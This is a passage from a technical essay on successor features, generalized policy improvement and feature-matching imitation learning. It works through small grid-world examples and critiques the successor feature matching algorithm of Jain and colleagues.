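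*Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates* (Alver and Precup, 2021) handles rewards outside the span by letting the weights vary from state to state. Its experiments used a grid with two types of items. In one task the agent had to collect all items of one type before the other, and in another it had to collect whichever type was more abundant. No fixed weights express either goal. A second learner chose one of five weight vectors in each state, and GPI used it to select an action. With a well-chosen library, the agent reached the final performance of a deep Q-network trained directly on the task. The agent had to learn from rewards which weights to choose, so it no longer adapted immediately.

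### Choosing the library

In 2017, Barreto and colleagues proposed using distances between weights to limit the size of the library. An agent could store a new policy only if its weights were far enough from those already stored, or, once the library was full, replace the stored policy whose weights were nearest. But neither rule determines which tasks the agent should train on.

Base tasks may produce useless policies even if their rewards span every reward of interest. Barreto and colleagues (2018) gave the example of making all the base rewards in the 3D room negative. The span would be the same, but standing still would be optimal in every base task, and GPI over the resulting policies would be poor at collecting anything. They left open how to choose a good set of behaviours.

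Alver and Precup's answer is a set of independent policies, each of which collects one feature while avoiding all the others. To train such a policy, they give one feature a positive weight and every other feature a negative one. They proved that GPI over one such policy per feature achieves the highest possible total reward under any weights, provided that the following conditions hold:

- Transitions are deterministic, since chance could otherwise make a policy pick up a feature that it is trying to avoid.
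- Each feature is either zero or a fixed positive amount, and from any start the agent can collect all of it without collecting any other.
- The total reward is undiscounted, so an agent that takes a long detour scores as well as one that goes directly.

They tested this in a 10-by-10 grid with red and green items. The usual library in earlier work, with one policy for weights (1, 0) and one for (0, 1), performed poorly when one type of item was good and the other bad. A policy trained with a weight of zero on green items does not learn to avoid them, so neither stored policy provides a route that avoids the bad items. Two independent policies did well across all 17 test tasks, and adding up to three more brought no improvement. The pair still outperformed the usual library when the weights changed every 500,000 steps and the agent had to infer them from rewards.

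In *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*, Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019) make a similar argument for reaching goals. They divide the range of each of k independently controllable properties, such as an object's position or colour, into m intervals, and train one policy to reach each interval. GPI over these k × m policies can then achieve at least (m + 1)^k goals, where the extra 1 is the option that a property does not matter. With three properties and five intervals each, 15 policies cover at least 216 goals. The result applies only when the order of steps is irrelevant, as it is in putting toys into a box but not in cooking a meal.

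Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, instead choose each new training task based on where the current library might be weakest. They aim for a convex coverage set, a collection of feature totals that includes those of an optimal policy for every set of weights under consideration. GPI over the corresponding policies is optimal for all those weights because it does at least as well as the best stored policy.

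Their method, an extension of an algorithm called optimistic linear support, first trains on weights that put everything on one feature. In the small world, this gives policies with feature totals (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). Among weights that sum to 1, the two policies are equally good at (0.5, 0.5), where each is worth 0.45. A point like this, where the best stored policy changes, is called a corner. An earlier theorem shows that the gap between the best stored policy and the optimum is always largest at a corner, so the method trains there next and finds the route to T3, worth 0.72. This creates new corners at (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Training at those corners finds nothing better than 0.72, so the set is complete with three policies. When there are several corners, the method starts with the one that has the most room for improvement according to an optimistic estimate.

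GPI can work without some of these policies. In the small world, the first two were enough. Alegre and colleagues similarly found that GPI over three policies recovered the entire coverage set in Deep Sea Treasure, a grid where a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. In a robot-arm task with four targets, their method solved the problem after five policies. Competing methods needed about three times as many further iterations to come close to that performance, and they never reached it.

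Alegre and colleagues also compared their method with independent policies, which performed poorly in a four-room world. They attribute this to discounting, which Alver and Precup's guarantee does not cover. The guarantee from Alegre and colleagues covers discounting and random transitions, but only for non-negative weights that sum to 1. They describe this restriction as harmless because rescaling a reward does not change which policies are optimal. However, multiplying by a positive number leaves negative weights negative, and Alver and Precup found that the usual library performed worst when the weights had mixed signs.

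### One network for many policies

A separate set of successor features for each policy takes up memory, and what the agent learns about one policy does not directly improve its predictions for another. In 2018, Diana Borsa and colleagues proposed universal successor features approximators, which replace the library with a single network. The network takes a state, an action and a vector z, and predicts the successor features of the policy that is optimal under weights z. The vector z selects the policy, while w gives the reward for evaluating it, so the predicted value is ψ(s, a, z)·w. GPI then searches over a set C of such vectors:

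π(s) = argmax_a max_{z∈C} ψ(s, a, z)·w.

If C contains only the training weights, the agent performs GPI over an ordinary library of policies. If C contains only the new weights w, the agent relies on the network to predict the behaviour of a policy it may never have trained.

In the small world, a network trained at z = (1, 0) and z = (0, 1) would have to generalize to z = (1, 1), where the policy goes to T3. If it averaged its two predictions for action a in S, it would output (0.81, 0.36), which is worth 1.17 under weights (1, 1) and corresponds to no single route. Including the two training vectors in C restores the correct value of 1.44. But a larger C also adds predictions that might be too high, and the error term in Theorem 1 depends on the worst of them.

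Barreto and colleagues noted that one can treat the maximum over a library as a function of state, action and weights, and that an agent could in principle infer the weights from its observations before receiving any reward. Later work has applied the idea to imitation. ΨΦ-learning applies GPI to policies inferred from other agents' demonstrations, and some zero-shot models learn successor features for a family of policies without rewards.

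## Why matching feature totals matches returns

Generalized policy improvement requires the new task's weights, which an imitation learner does not have. The learner does not need them if its policy collects about as much of each feature as the demonstrator's policy does.

Let μ(π) be the feature totals of a policy π, which are its successor features averaged over starting states and first actions. If the reward is φ·w, the return of π is μ(π)·w, because Q = ψ·w. Let μ_E be the demonstrator's totals. The imitation gap, which is the demonstrator's return minus the learner's under the demonstrator's true reward, is then

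μ_E·w − μ(π)·w = (μ_E − μ(π))·w.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. If w has length at most B, and the two sets of totals differ by a vector of length at most ε, then

(μ_E − μ(π))·w ≤ ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖ × ‖w‖ ≤ Bε.

Abbeel and Ng built their algorithm on this inequality, with B = 1. The bound does not depend on the direction of w, so a learner can come close to the demonstrator's return without identifying the demonstrator's reward. The bound needs a limit on the length of w, because doubling every weight doubles the gap in return while leaving both policies unchanged. It also needs the reward to lie in the span of the features, because any part of the reward outside that span adds further error.

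In the small world, the demonstrator goes to T3 and has feature totals (0.72, 0.72). A learner that goes to T1 has totals (0.9, 0). The difference is (−0.18, 0.72), with length 0.742. The true weights (1, 1) have length 1.414, so the inequality limits the gap in return to 1.05. The actual gap is smaller, 1.44 − 0.9 = 0.54, because the true weights do not point in the same direction as the difference.

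The guarantee covers only the average return. Suppose Y had a fourth exit with features (0.5, 0.5). A policy that always took it would have the same totals, (0.45, 0.45), as a policy that went to T1 in half of its runs and to T2 in the other half. Under weights (1, 0), the first policy always returns 0.45, while the second returns either 0.9 or 0. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, point out that even a learner with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy may not share the demonstrator's attitude to risk, which matters when the demonstrator is a cautious driver or investor.

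The learner also has to estimate μ_E, by adding up the discounted features along each recording and averaging over the recordings. With k features between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng show that their algorithm comes within ε of the demonstrator's return with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of recordings is at least

(2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × ln(2k/δ).

For two features, a discount factor of 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 175,000 recordings, a worst-case figure. In the small world, nothing is random and the demonstrator always takes the same route, so a single recording gives μ_E exactly.

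### An adversary that picks the weights

Since the learner does not know w, it can prepare for the worst case. This turns imitation into a game in which an adversary picks the weights that make the gap as large as possible and the learner picks a policy that keeps it small:

min over π of max over ‖w‖ ≤ B of (μ_E − μ(π))·w.

The adversary's best reply requires no search. Among vectors of a given length, the one with the largest dot product with the difference in totals points in the same direction as that difference. The best reply is therefore

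w* = B × (μ_E − μ(π)) / ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖,

and the gap under these weights is exactly B‖μ_E − μ(π)‖. Jain and colleagues call this vector the witness, because it describes the reward that most clearly separates the learner from the demonstrator. With the adversary's move solved, all that remains of the game is to minimize the distance between two vectors. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, derive the same reduction for weights of length at most 1.

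For the learner at T1 and B = 1, the witness is about (−0.24, 0.97). Under this reward the demonstrator's return is 0.52 and the learner's is −0.22, a gap of 0.74. The first weight is negative only because the learner currently collects more of the first feature than the demonstrator does, so it does not imply that the demonstrator dislikes that feature.

A different limit on the weights gives a different distance. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1. The adversary then does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner falls furthest short of the demonstrator. The learner is no longer penalized for exceeding the demonstrator's totals, so it can do better than a poor demonstrator, whereas a learner that matches totals does almost as badly as the demonstrator. For example, a demonstrator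 that goes to T1 and T2 equally often has totals (0.45, 0.45). A learner playing Syed and Schapire's game would go to T3 and get 0.27 more reward than the demonstrator under any weights they allow.

This advantage depends on knowing in advance that more of each feature is better. If the true weights were (−1, −1), going to T3 would return −1.44, compared with −0.9 for the demonstrator. An observer who is unsure of the signs can add a negated copy of every feature. Exceeding the demonstrator's total then counts against the learner as much as falling short of it, so the advantage disappears.

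### Best replies that cycle

In the small world, repeatedly computing the witness from the closed form and finding the optimal policy for it never reaches T3. The table shows each route's return when the reward weights are the difference in totals. Scaling the difference to length B would not change which route is best.

| Learner's totals | Difference from demonstrator | Return to T1 | Return to T2 | Return to T3 | Best reply |
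|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0) | (−0.18, 0.72) | −0.162 | 0.648 | 0.389 | T2 |
| (0, 0.9) | (0.72, −0.18) | 0.648 | −0.162 | 0.389 | T1 |
| (0.45, 0.45) | (0.27, 0.27) | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.389 | T3 |

A learner at T1 has too little of the second feature, so it switches to T2, which has the most of it. It then has too little of the first feature and switches back to T1. It passes over T3 both times because T3 ranks second.

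Brantley and colleagues show that the feature totals policies can achieve form a convex set, and that each extreme point of the set is achieved by a policy that is optimal under some weights. In the small world, the set is a triangle with vertices (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and (0.72, 0.72). A full best reply moves to a vertex, however small the remaining difference is.

Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm avoids the cycle by remembering where it has been. It keeps a running point, which starts at the totals of an arbitrary first policy, and repeats these steps:

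1. Subtract the running point from μ_E to get the weights. Stop if their length is at most ε.
2. Find the optimal policy for those weights and compute its totals.
3. Draw the line through the running point and the new totals, and move the running point to the place on the line nearest to μ_E.

The algorithm starts from T1. Its first weights are (−0.18, 0.72), and the best policy for them goes to T2. On the line between T1's totals (0.9, 0) and T2's totals (0, 0.9), the nearest point to μ_E = (0.72, 0.72) is the midpoint, (0.45, 0.45). The next weights are therefore (0.27, 0.27), which make T3 the best exit, as in the last row of the table. The line from the midpoint to T3's totals passes through μ_E, so the difference falls to zero and the algorithm stops.

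The running point always corresponds to a mixture of the policies found so far. To follow a mixture, the learner picks one policy at random at the start of each run and keeps to it. Mixtures are necessary when the demonstrator's behavior varies from run to run. For example, if it goes to T3 in 80% of its runs and to T1 and T2 in 10% each, its totals are (0.666, 0.666). The algorithm again goes through T2 and the midpoint, but then moves only 80% of the way to T3, which gives a mixture with the demonstrator's proportions.

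Abbeel and Ng also give a max-margin version, which looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. A support vector machine solves the same problem when it separates two classes of points. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* accordingly treats the learned "reward" as a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator from those policies. The final weights in the small world, (0.27, 0.27), happen to be proportional to the true ones. But a demonstrator with weights (2, 1) would also go to T3, and the algorithm would again end with (0.27, 0.27).

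Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop within a number of rounds that grows slightly faster than k/((1 − γ)²ε²). This bound is also very loose. For two features, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is about 198,000 rounds, but two rounds are enough in the small world. In their grid experiment with 64 features, both versions converged at similar rates over 30 rounds, with the projection version slightly ahead.

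Every round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. Syed and Schapire's algorithm also does this, but it needs fewer rounds when there are many features, because the number of rounds grows with ln k instead of k ln k, where k is the number of features. Their adversary starts with equal weights and, after each round, multiplies them by factors that shift weight towards the features where the latest policy did worst, instead of jumping to its best reply. In the small world, equal weights already lead to T3.

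### Larger classes of reward

Ziebart and colleagues kept the linear reward but objected that matching totals does not determine the policy. With the fourth exit added to the small world, for example, infinitely many mixtures of T1, T2 and that exit have totals (0.45, 0.45). Their maximum-entropy method chooses the matching distribution that spreads probability most evenly over routes. Here it gives each of the three exits a probability of one third.

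In a world without randomness, the method makes the probability of a route proportional to exp(w·f), where f is the route's feature total. It adjusts w to make the recorded routes as likely as possible, and the gradient of their average log-likelihood is

μ_E − μ(w),

where μ(w) is the model's expected total. This is the direction of the witness again, but the method takes a step in that direction instead of adopting it as the new reward. In the original small world, weights of zero make the three routes equally likely, with average totals (0.54, 0.54). For the demonstrator that goes to T3 in 80% of its runs, the gradient is (0.126, 0.126), so both weights rise. They settle at about (3.85, 3.85), where the model also goes to T3 80% of the time. If the demonstrator always went to T3, the weights would grow without limit.

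Other methods let the adversary choose nonlinear rewards too. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a general game in which the adversary picks any function from a chosen class and tries to separate the learner's average score from the demonstrator's. If the class contains the true reward and no function in it separates the two scores by more than ε per step, the imitation gap over T steps is at most proportional to εT.

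For methods that match action values using only the recordings, the bound on lost return is proportional to εT², so it quadruples when the task is twice as long. Methods that match feature totals act in the environment, but a single mistake can still lose them a lot of return. In one of Swamy and colleagues' examples, one wrong action at the start traps the learner in a bad state for good. A learner that makes this mistake with probability ε loses about εT on average, so no method that matches feature totals can guarantee a loss that grows more slowly than εT.

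Ho and Ermon allowed the reward to be any function of state and action. They showed that inferring a reward and then optimizing it, with a bonus for random behaviour, is equivalent to choosing a policy whose occupancy is close to the demonstrator's. The penalty that the inference places on each reward determines how to measure closeness. If the penalty rules out all but linear rewards, the result is feature matching. If there is no penalty, the learner must match the demonstrator's occupancy of every state and action exactly. This is impractical with a limited number of recordings, because most state–action pairs in a large environment never appear in them and the learner would have to avoid all of those pairs.

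Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), Ho and Ermon's method, is a compromise. It trains a neural network called a discriminator to estimate the probability D(s, a) that a state–action pair came from the demonstrator. The discriminator maximizes

E_E[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))],

where the first average is over the demonstrator's pairs and the second is over the learner's. The policy then trains on a reward that is higher where D is higher. In *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), the resulting objective appears as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, minus a multiple of the policy's entropy. This divergence measures how well an ideal discriminator could tell the two apart.

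In the small world, if the learner goes to T1, an ideal discriminator would give action a in S a 0.5 probability of coming from the expert, since both agents take it. In X, it would give the move to T3 a probability of 1 and the move to T1 a probability of 0, which favours the correct exit. The linear witness also scored T3 above T1. It led the learner the wrong way only because it scored T2, which lies beyond Y, higher still. Neither agent has visited Y, so the discriminator has no data there. A network that happened to give Y a high score would send the learner the wrong way until it was retrained on data from Y.

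### The cost of a neural adversary

A linear adversary computes its reply by subtracting two vectors, while a neural adversary has to learn its reply from samples, and that reply goes out of date whenever the policy changes. Sen and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization*, trace much of GAIL's inefficiency to the interaction of three networks that train at the same time. The policy chooses actions, the critic predicts the policy's future rewards, and the discriminator supplies those rewards. Updating the discriminator makes the critic's predictions wrong, and updating the policy changes the data that the other two depend on.

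The discriminator can also be too accurate. If the reward is log D and the discriminator gives the learner's actions a probability of 0, the reward is minus infinity. Sen and Bhatnagar avoid this by training their reward model towards a probability of 0.5 on the learner's actions.

They still consider GAIL stable in many environments when it uses trust region policy optimization, which limits how far the policy can move in one update. GAIL also needs relatively few demonstrations, but it needs a lot of interaction with the environment because it makes many small updates and discards its data after each one. On a physical robot, that much interaction causes wear and tear.

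Taking small steps at least takes less computation than solving a full reinforcement learning problem every time the reward changes, as older IRL methods do. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, argue that those methods solve an easy problem by solving a series of harder ones. Their own method uses the states in the demonstrations so that the learner can skip most of its exploration, which speeds up learning exponentially in theory and significantly in their control experiments.

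Jain and colleagues add that adversarial methods require the designer to specify the class of rewards in advance and often need several tricks to keep training stable. The 2021 moment-matching paper calls GAIL brittle. Both papers were proposing alternatives to GAIL.

When rewards are linear in the features, the learner can update its policy in small steps without training a discriminator. Ho and Ermon describe earlier work that alternated between computing the reward in closed form and making a limited policy update. This method trained large neural-network policies in environments with hundreds of observation dimensions, but only where linear rewards described the demonstrator's behaviour well.

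Small steps also remove the cycle in the small world. A learner that starts at T1 and gradually mixes in the best reply first shifts towards T2. Once it goes to T2 in more than 32% of its runs, T3 becomes the best reply and remains so until the learner's totals match the demonstrator's. Successor feature matching, the method of Jain and colleagues, takes such steps by gradient descent. It uses successor features to estimate both the witness and the value of each action under that witness.

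## The successor feature matching algorithm

Jain and colleagues use the distance between the learner's and the demonstrator's feature totals as a loss for the policy, and reduce it with an actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy network, the actor, alongside a critic. In successor feature matching (SFM), a network that predicts ψ takes the critic's place, with 128 outputs instead of one. The learner repeats these steps:

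1. Act in the environment, with some random noise for exploration, and add the transitions to a replay buffer, which stores past experience.
2. Compute the demonstrator's feature totals μ_E with the current features.
3. Draw a batch of transitions from the buffer and update ψ by TD learning.
4. Use ψ and replayed transitions to estimate the learner's feature totals μ(π).
5. Subtract the learner's totals from the demonstrator's to get the witness, w = μ_E − μ(π).
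6. Update the policy so that its actions have a higher ψ·w.
7. Update the network that computes the features, using a separate loss.

The recordings used to estimate μ_E stop after 1,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next feature would have a weight of only about 0.00004, so leaving out the later steps barely changes the estimate.

The TD step uses the loss described earlier, with next actions from the learner's current policy. The paper's pseudocode omits γ from the target, but the loss in the text and the formulas in the appendix include it. Jain and colleagues attach features to the current state, while in the small world features count when the agent enters a state. This one-step difference in timing does not affect the argument, so the calculations below keep the small world's convention.

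SFM trains two copies of the ψ network. TD3, one of the two actor-critic algorithms that Jain and colleagues adapted, also has two critics and uses the lower prediction, because a policy trained to maximize value will favor actions whose values are overestimated. Jain and colleagues found that averaging the two predictions worked better for ψ. The witness can have negative weights, and if a feature's weight is −0.18, underestimating that feature's total leads to overestimating the action's value.

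The other algorithm, TD7, keeps a copy of the policy with the highest return so far. An imitator doesn't observe returns, so SFM ranks policies by how close the feature totals of their runs are to the demonstrator's.

### Start-state totals from replayed transitions

Let f(s) = ψ(s, π(s)) be the feature totals that the learner's policy would collect from state s. The quantity to match is the average of f over starting states. Evaluating ψ at the starting states is enough to compute this average, but a loss written that way would give no signal for updating the policy in other states. In Proposition 1, Jain and colleagues therefore rewrite the average in terms of transitions from the buffer.

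Take any recorded run s₀, s₁, s₂, …, and add up the discounted differences between f at each state and γ times f at the next:

[f(s₀) − γf(s₁)] + γ[f(s₁) − γf(s₂)] + γ²[f(s₂) − γf(s₃)] + …

Each negative term cancels the positive term that follows it, so only f(s₀) remains. To turn the sum into an average, note that the weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ). If the learner samples step t of a run with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, then

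E[f(s₀)] = (1/(1 − γ)) × E[f(s) − γf(s′)].

The cancellation doesn't depend on how the agent chose its actions, so the run can come from any policy that starts from the same distribution of states. Suppose that in the small world the learner's policy goes to T1, and the buffer contains an old run from S through Y to T2. The learner's policy has f(S) = (0.9, 0) and f(Y) = (0, 1), and f is zero at the exits. The first step contributes (0.9, 0) − 0.9 × (0, 1) = (0.9, −0.9), and the second contributes 0.9 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.9). The sum is (0.9, 0), which matches the learner's totals even though the recorded run ended at a different exit. The calculation assumes that ψ is already accurate, because rearranging its predictions does not correct errors in them.

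The proposition also depends on the sampling probabilities. The proof assumes that the buffer represents discounted occupancy, in which early steps count for more. Algorithm 1 draws batches from the buffer without discount weights, and the appendix describes the draws as independent and identically distributed. This uniform replay estimates a different quantity from the one in the proof.

The difference is clearest when the buffer contains only runs of the learner's current policy. By the Bellman equation, f(s) − γf(s′) then equals the features of one step on average. Uniform sampling therefore gives the average features per step, divided by 1 − γ, and weights early and late steps equally.

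Suppose speed is the only feature and the discount factor is 0.99. If a runner stands still for the first 50 of 1,000 steps and then moves at speed 1, its discounted total from the start is about 60.5, while the uniform estimate is 95. If the demonstrator behaves identically, a perfect imitator appears to collect 34.5 too much speed, so the witness penalizes speed. The error is much smaller if the runner starts moving sooner. With five idle steps, the two figures are 95.1 and 99.5.

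In the small world, where runs last two steps, uniform sampling of the old run through Y gives (4.5, 0.5) instead of (0.9, 0). Jain and colleagues tested only tasks in which the agent keeps moving until a time limit, so such short runs did not arise. One could correct the estimate by storing each transition's step number and weighting it by γᵗ, but most transitions in the buffer would then have very little weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 100 steps of a run have about 63% of the total weight.

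Ordinary actor-critic algorithms also replay transitions uniformly, which changes how much each state influences the policy update. In SFM, uniform replay also changes the estimate of μ(π), and therefore the reward that the policy is trained to maximize.

### The policy gradient

Let θ be the parameters of the policy. The loss is half the squared distance between the feature totals:

U(θ) = ½‖μ(π) − μ_E‖².

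By the chain rule, its gradient is

∇U = Σᵢ (μᵢ(π) − μ_E,ᵢ) ∇μᵢ(π) = −Σᵢ wᵢ ∇μᵢ(π),

where i runs over the features and w is the witness μ_E − μ(π). The final sum is the gradient of the return μ(π)·w with the weights held fixed. A step that lowers the distance is therefore an ordinary policy-improvement step for the reward φ·w, after which the learner recomputes the weights. SFM uses the full difference instead of scaling it to a fixed length, so the reward shrinks as the totals come together.

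What remains is the gradient of μ(π). Jain and colleagues use a deterministic policy, which outputs a single action, such as a set of joint torques, in each state. Changing θ affects f(s) both through the action taken now and through all later actions:

∇f(s) = g(s) + γE[∇f(s′)], where g(s) = ∇π(s) ∇ₐψ(s, a) at a = π(s).

Here g(s) is the effect of changing only the current action. Applying the equation repeatedly gives

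∇E[f(s₀)] = E[g(s₀) + γg(s₁) + γ²g(s₂) + …].

The left side is ∇μ(π), and the states on the right are those that the learner's current policy visits. Written as an average over the learner's discounted occupancy, the gradient of the loss is

∇U = −(1/(1 − γ)) × Σᵢ wᵢ E[gᵢ(s)].

This has the same form as Proposition 2 of Jain and colleagues, except that they average over states from the replay buffer. If those states follow the learner's discounted occupancy and ψ is accurate, the SFM update is exact gradient descent on half the squared distance. In practice, the actor shifts its action in each sampled state in the direction that raises ψ(s, a)·w, as it would with an ordinary critic.

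Jain and colleagues derive their formula by substituting Proposition 1 into the loss and differentiating f(s) while treating γf(s′) as a constant. Holding γf(s′) constant is needed to get the right answer, although it looks like an approximation. If one kept ψ fixed and differentiated through the actions in both states, the terms would cancel along each run as before, leaving only g(s₀), and the policy would get no training after the first step.

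In the small world, θ can be the pair (p, q), where p is the probability that the learner goes from S to X and q is the probability that it goes from X to T3. A learner that always goes to T1 has p = 1 and q = 0, and its witness is (−0.18, 0.72).

- In S, action a has a value of −0.162 under the witness and action b has 0.648, so the derivative of the return with respect to p is −0.162 − 0.648 = −0.81.
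- In X, entering T3 is worth 0.432 and entering T1 is worth −0.18. The occupancy of X is 0.9, so the derivative with respect to q is 0.9 × 0.612 = 0.551.

A step of size 0.1 changes p to 0.919 and q to 0.055, and the distance between the totals falls from 0.742 to 0.618. The learner now goes to Y in some runs, as it did when it followed full best replies, but it has also begun to choose T3 at X. With small enough steps, the learner can stop changing only at p = q = 1, where it matches the demonstrator.

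*Revisiting Successor Features for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier workshop paper on SFM by Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), describes the learner as matching greedily. According to its abstract, the method works with existing value-based algorithms, which choose actions directly from their estimated values. However, the paper's algorithm has a deterministic actor and uses the same kind of policy gradient. In the small world, a learner that always took the action with the highest ψ·w would go back to playing full best replies and cycling.

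The workshop version also had a second loss, which compared the learner's predicted totals at each state in the demonstration with the discounted features the demonstrator collected from then on. In X, for example, a learner heading for T1 would predict (1, 0), but the demonstrator collected (0.8, 0.8), so the loss would push the learner towards T3. The later paper keeps only the loss on totals from the start.

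### What replayed states cost

The buffer also contains states that older policies visited, so the average of g is not over the learner's own occupancy. If the policy has separate parameters for every state, this mismatch changes only the size of the update in each state, so a small enough step still lowers the distance, provided that the witness and ψ are accurate and the buffer covers the states that the learner visits.

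Because a neural network shares its parameters across states, the wrong mixture of states can reverse an update. In the small world with p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the witness is (0.351, −0.054). Suppose the policy has one parameter, and raising it increases q four times as fast as p. Under the witness, increasing p raises the return at a rate of 0.273. Increasing q lowers it at a rate of 0.113 for each unit of occupancy in X.

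| Source of the states | Occupancy of X | Effect through p | Effect through q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learner's current policy | 0.45 | 0.273 | −0.204 | 0.069 |
| An old policy that always went through X | 0.90 | 0.273 | −0.408 | −0.136 |

The learner raises the parameter and gets closer to the demonstrator when it updates using its own states, but lowers the parameter and moves away when it uses the old policy's states. The rates are contrived, but they show that the off-policy update need not be a descent direction for the distance. The paper's proof cites earlier work on off-policy actor-critic methods to support the claim that the update is the direction of steepest increase in return. That claim is false in this example if return means the learner's return from the start.

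Sampling noise can also bias the gradient, which multiplies an estimate of w by an estimate of g. If both estimates come from the same batch, their errors are correlated, and the product is biased even if each estimate is unbiased. Jain and colleagues say in their appendix that an unbiased gradient requires independent batches, but Algorithm 1 uses one batch for both. With their batch size of 1,024, this bias is probably small.

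Even an exact gradient does not guarantee that the learner finds the best match. Feature totals are linear in occupancy, so the squared distance is convex in occupancy and every local minimum is global, but this need not hold in the policy's parameters. In the small world, the loss U is 0.2754 at p = 0, q = 1 and 0.2025 at p = 0.1, q = 0. Halfway between these settings it is 0.2426, which is above their average of 0.2390, so U is not convex in p and q.

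This does no harm in the small world, where descent can converge to only one point, but there is no such guarantee with a neural network. Jain and colleagues say that their procedure can ensure convergence to a local minimum, and they expect local minima to have a low distance, as they do for actor-critic methods in general. They also acknowledge that SFM does not solve the exploration problem. If the learner has never entered T3, its prediction for that exit is a guess, but the policy gradient still uses it.

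The deterministic policy also limits the algorithm. It always takes the same route from S, so it cannot reproduce the small-world demonstrator that goes to T3 in 80% of its runs and to T1 and T2 in 10% each. Jain and colleagues therefore also describe a version whose policy draws actions from a normal distribution. They add a bonus for randomness to keep that distribution from narrowing too quickly, so this version no longer minimizes the squared distance alone.

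### Demonstrations without actions

The algorithm uses the demonstrations only to compute μ_E. If the features depend only on states, the learner can do this by applying φ to each recorded state and adding up the discounted results, so the demonstrations don't have to include actions. The ψ network takes actions as input, but it trains on the learner's own experience, where the actions are known.

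In the small world, the recording S, X, T3 gives totals of (0.72, 0.72) whether or not it includes the actions. A learner with different actions could therefore use the same recording. For example, if it had three actions in S, two of which led to X, the demonstrator's totals would still be the right target.

Jain and colleagues give an example of a demonstration without actions, in which a person moves a robot's body by external force, so there are no motor commands to record. The learner still needs states in a form that φ accepts, and a video of a person walking does not directly provide a robot's joint angles. The learner must also be able to reach states similar to those in the demonstration.

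The restriction to state features also limits which rewards the guarantee covers. For a demonstrator trying to save energy, two actions might lead to the same state but use different amounts of energy. State features cannot distinguish these actions unless the state records the energy used. Without that record, the learner can match the feature totals and still choose the action that uses more energy.

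In that case, Jain and colleagues suggest learning features of states and actions. Computing μ_E would then require the demonstrator's actions. The workshop version says that its form of Proposition 1 applies only to state features, but the cancellation works for any function f of the state. The function ψ(s, π(s)) depends only on the state, whatever the features depend on, because the learner's policy π supplies the action.

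### Features that change during training

SFM learns φ while it learns the policy, so μ_E changes even though the recordings do not. The learner recomputes μ_E after each change to the features and blends the new value with earlier ones in an exponential moving average. This stabilizes training but makes μ_E lag behind the current features. Suppose the learner and the demonstrator both always go to T3, and the features of T3 change from (0.8, 0.8) to (1, 1). If the learner has fully updated ψ, its totals are now (0.9, 0.9). If the moving average has covered only half the change, the demonstrator's recorded totals are (0.81, 0.81), and the witness is (−0.09, −0.09) instead of zero.

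The features also cannot be trained to reduce the distance. If φ gave every state the same vector, such as (0.5, 0.5), every policy that ran indefinitely would have totals of (5, 5) with a discount factor of 0.9. The distance would be zero, and the policy would stop learning even if it imitated the expert badly. A feature network trained to reduce the distance could reach this solution without improving the imitation.

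Jain and colleagues therefore train φ with a loss that does not involve the demonstrator. In the version they favour, a second network predicts the next state s′ from φ(s) and the action. If φ were constant, this network would have no information about the current state and would predict poorly. The workshop version instead predicted φ(s′), the features of the next state, which a constant φ makes perfectly predictable because they are always the same. Both versions scale the output of φ to length 1, which rules out a vector of zeros but not other constant vectors. The workshop loss therefore does not exclude collapse to a constant φ, although training may still avoid it.

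A learner that observes rewards has another way to prevent collapse. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua et al., 2024) combines the TD loss with a reward-prediction loss. Constant features would predict the same reward everywhere, so they could not fit rewards that vary. An imitator has no rewards to predict, so its features must preserve some other information about the world.

### Is the method non-adversarial?

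Jain and colleagues call SFM non-adversarial because it learns no reward function and optimizes the policy directly instead of solving a game. Yet the proof of their policy gradient defines a reward whose weights are the witness and asks how to increase the return under it. The game is also still present in the loss. For any vector x,

½‖x‖² = max over w of (w·x − ½‖w‖²),

and the maximum is at w = x. With x = μ_E − μ(π), minimizing the left side is a game against an adversary that chooses reward weights to expose the gap and pays a penalty for large ones. Its best reply is the witness that SFM computes by subtraction. The learner is therefore still trying to do well under a reward chosen to expose its shortcomings, and that reward changes whenever its behaviour does.

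The label "non-adversarial" accurately describes how SFM is trained. SFM has no discriminator that can lag behind the policy or become overconfident, and it does not use the gradient penalties, special optimizer and learning-rate schedule that Jain and colleagues used to stabilize the adversarial methods in their comparison. The features are not an adversary either, because their loss does not depend on the difference between learner and demonstrator.

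Successor features also let the SFM learner evaluate its actions under new witness weights immediately, because ψ does not depend on the witness. GAIL has to retrain its critic whenever the discriminator changes, whereas SFM has to retrain ψ only when the policy or the features change.

*SR-Reward* is non-adversarial in a stricter sense, because its reward does not depend on the learner's policy. It learns the reward from recorded demonstrations, using a successor representation of the states that the demonstrator is likely to visit. Jain and colleagues also describe IQ-Learn, an earlier method that directly estimates the demonstrator's action values, as non-adversarial. IQ-Learn requires the demonstrator's actions, whereas SFM is, to their knowledge, the first non-adversarial method that learns from states alone while interacting with the environment.

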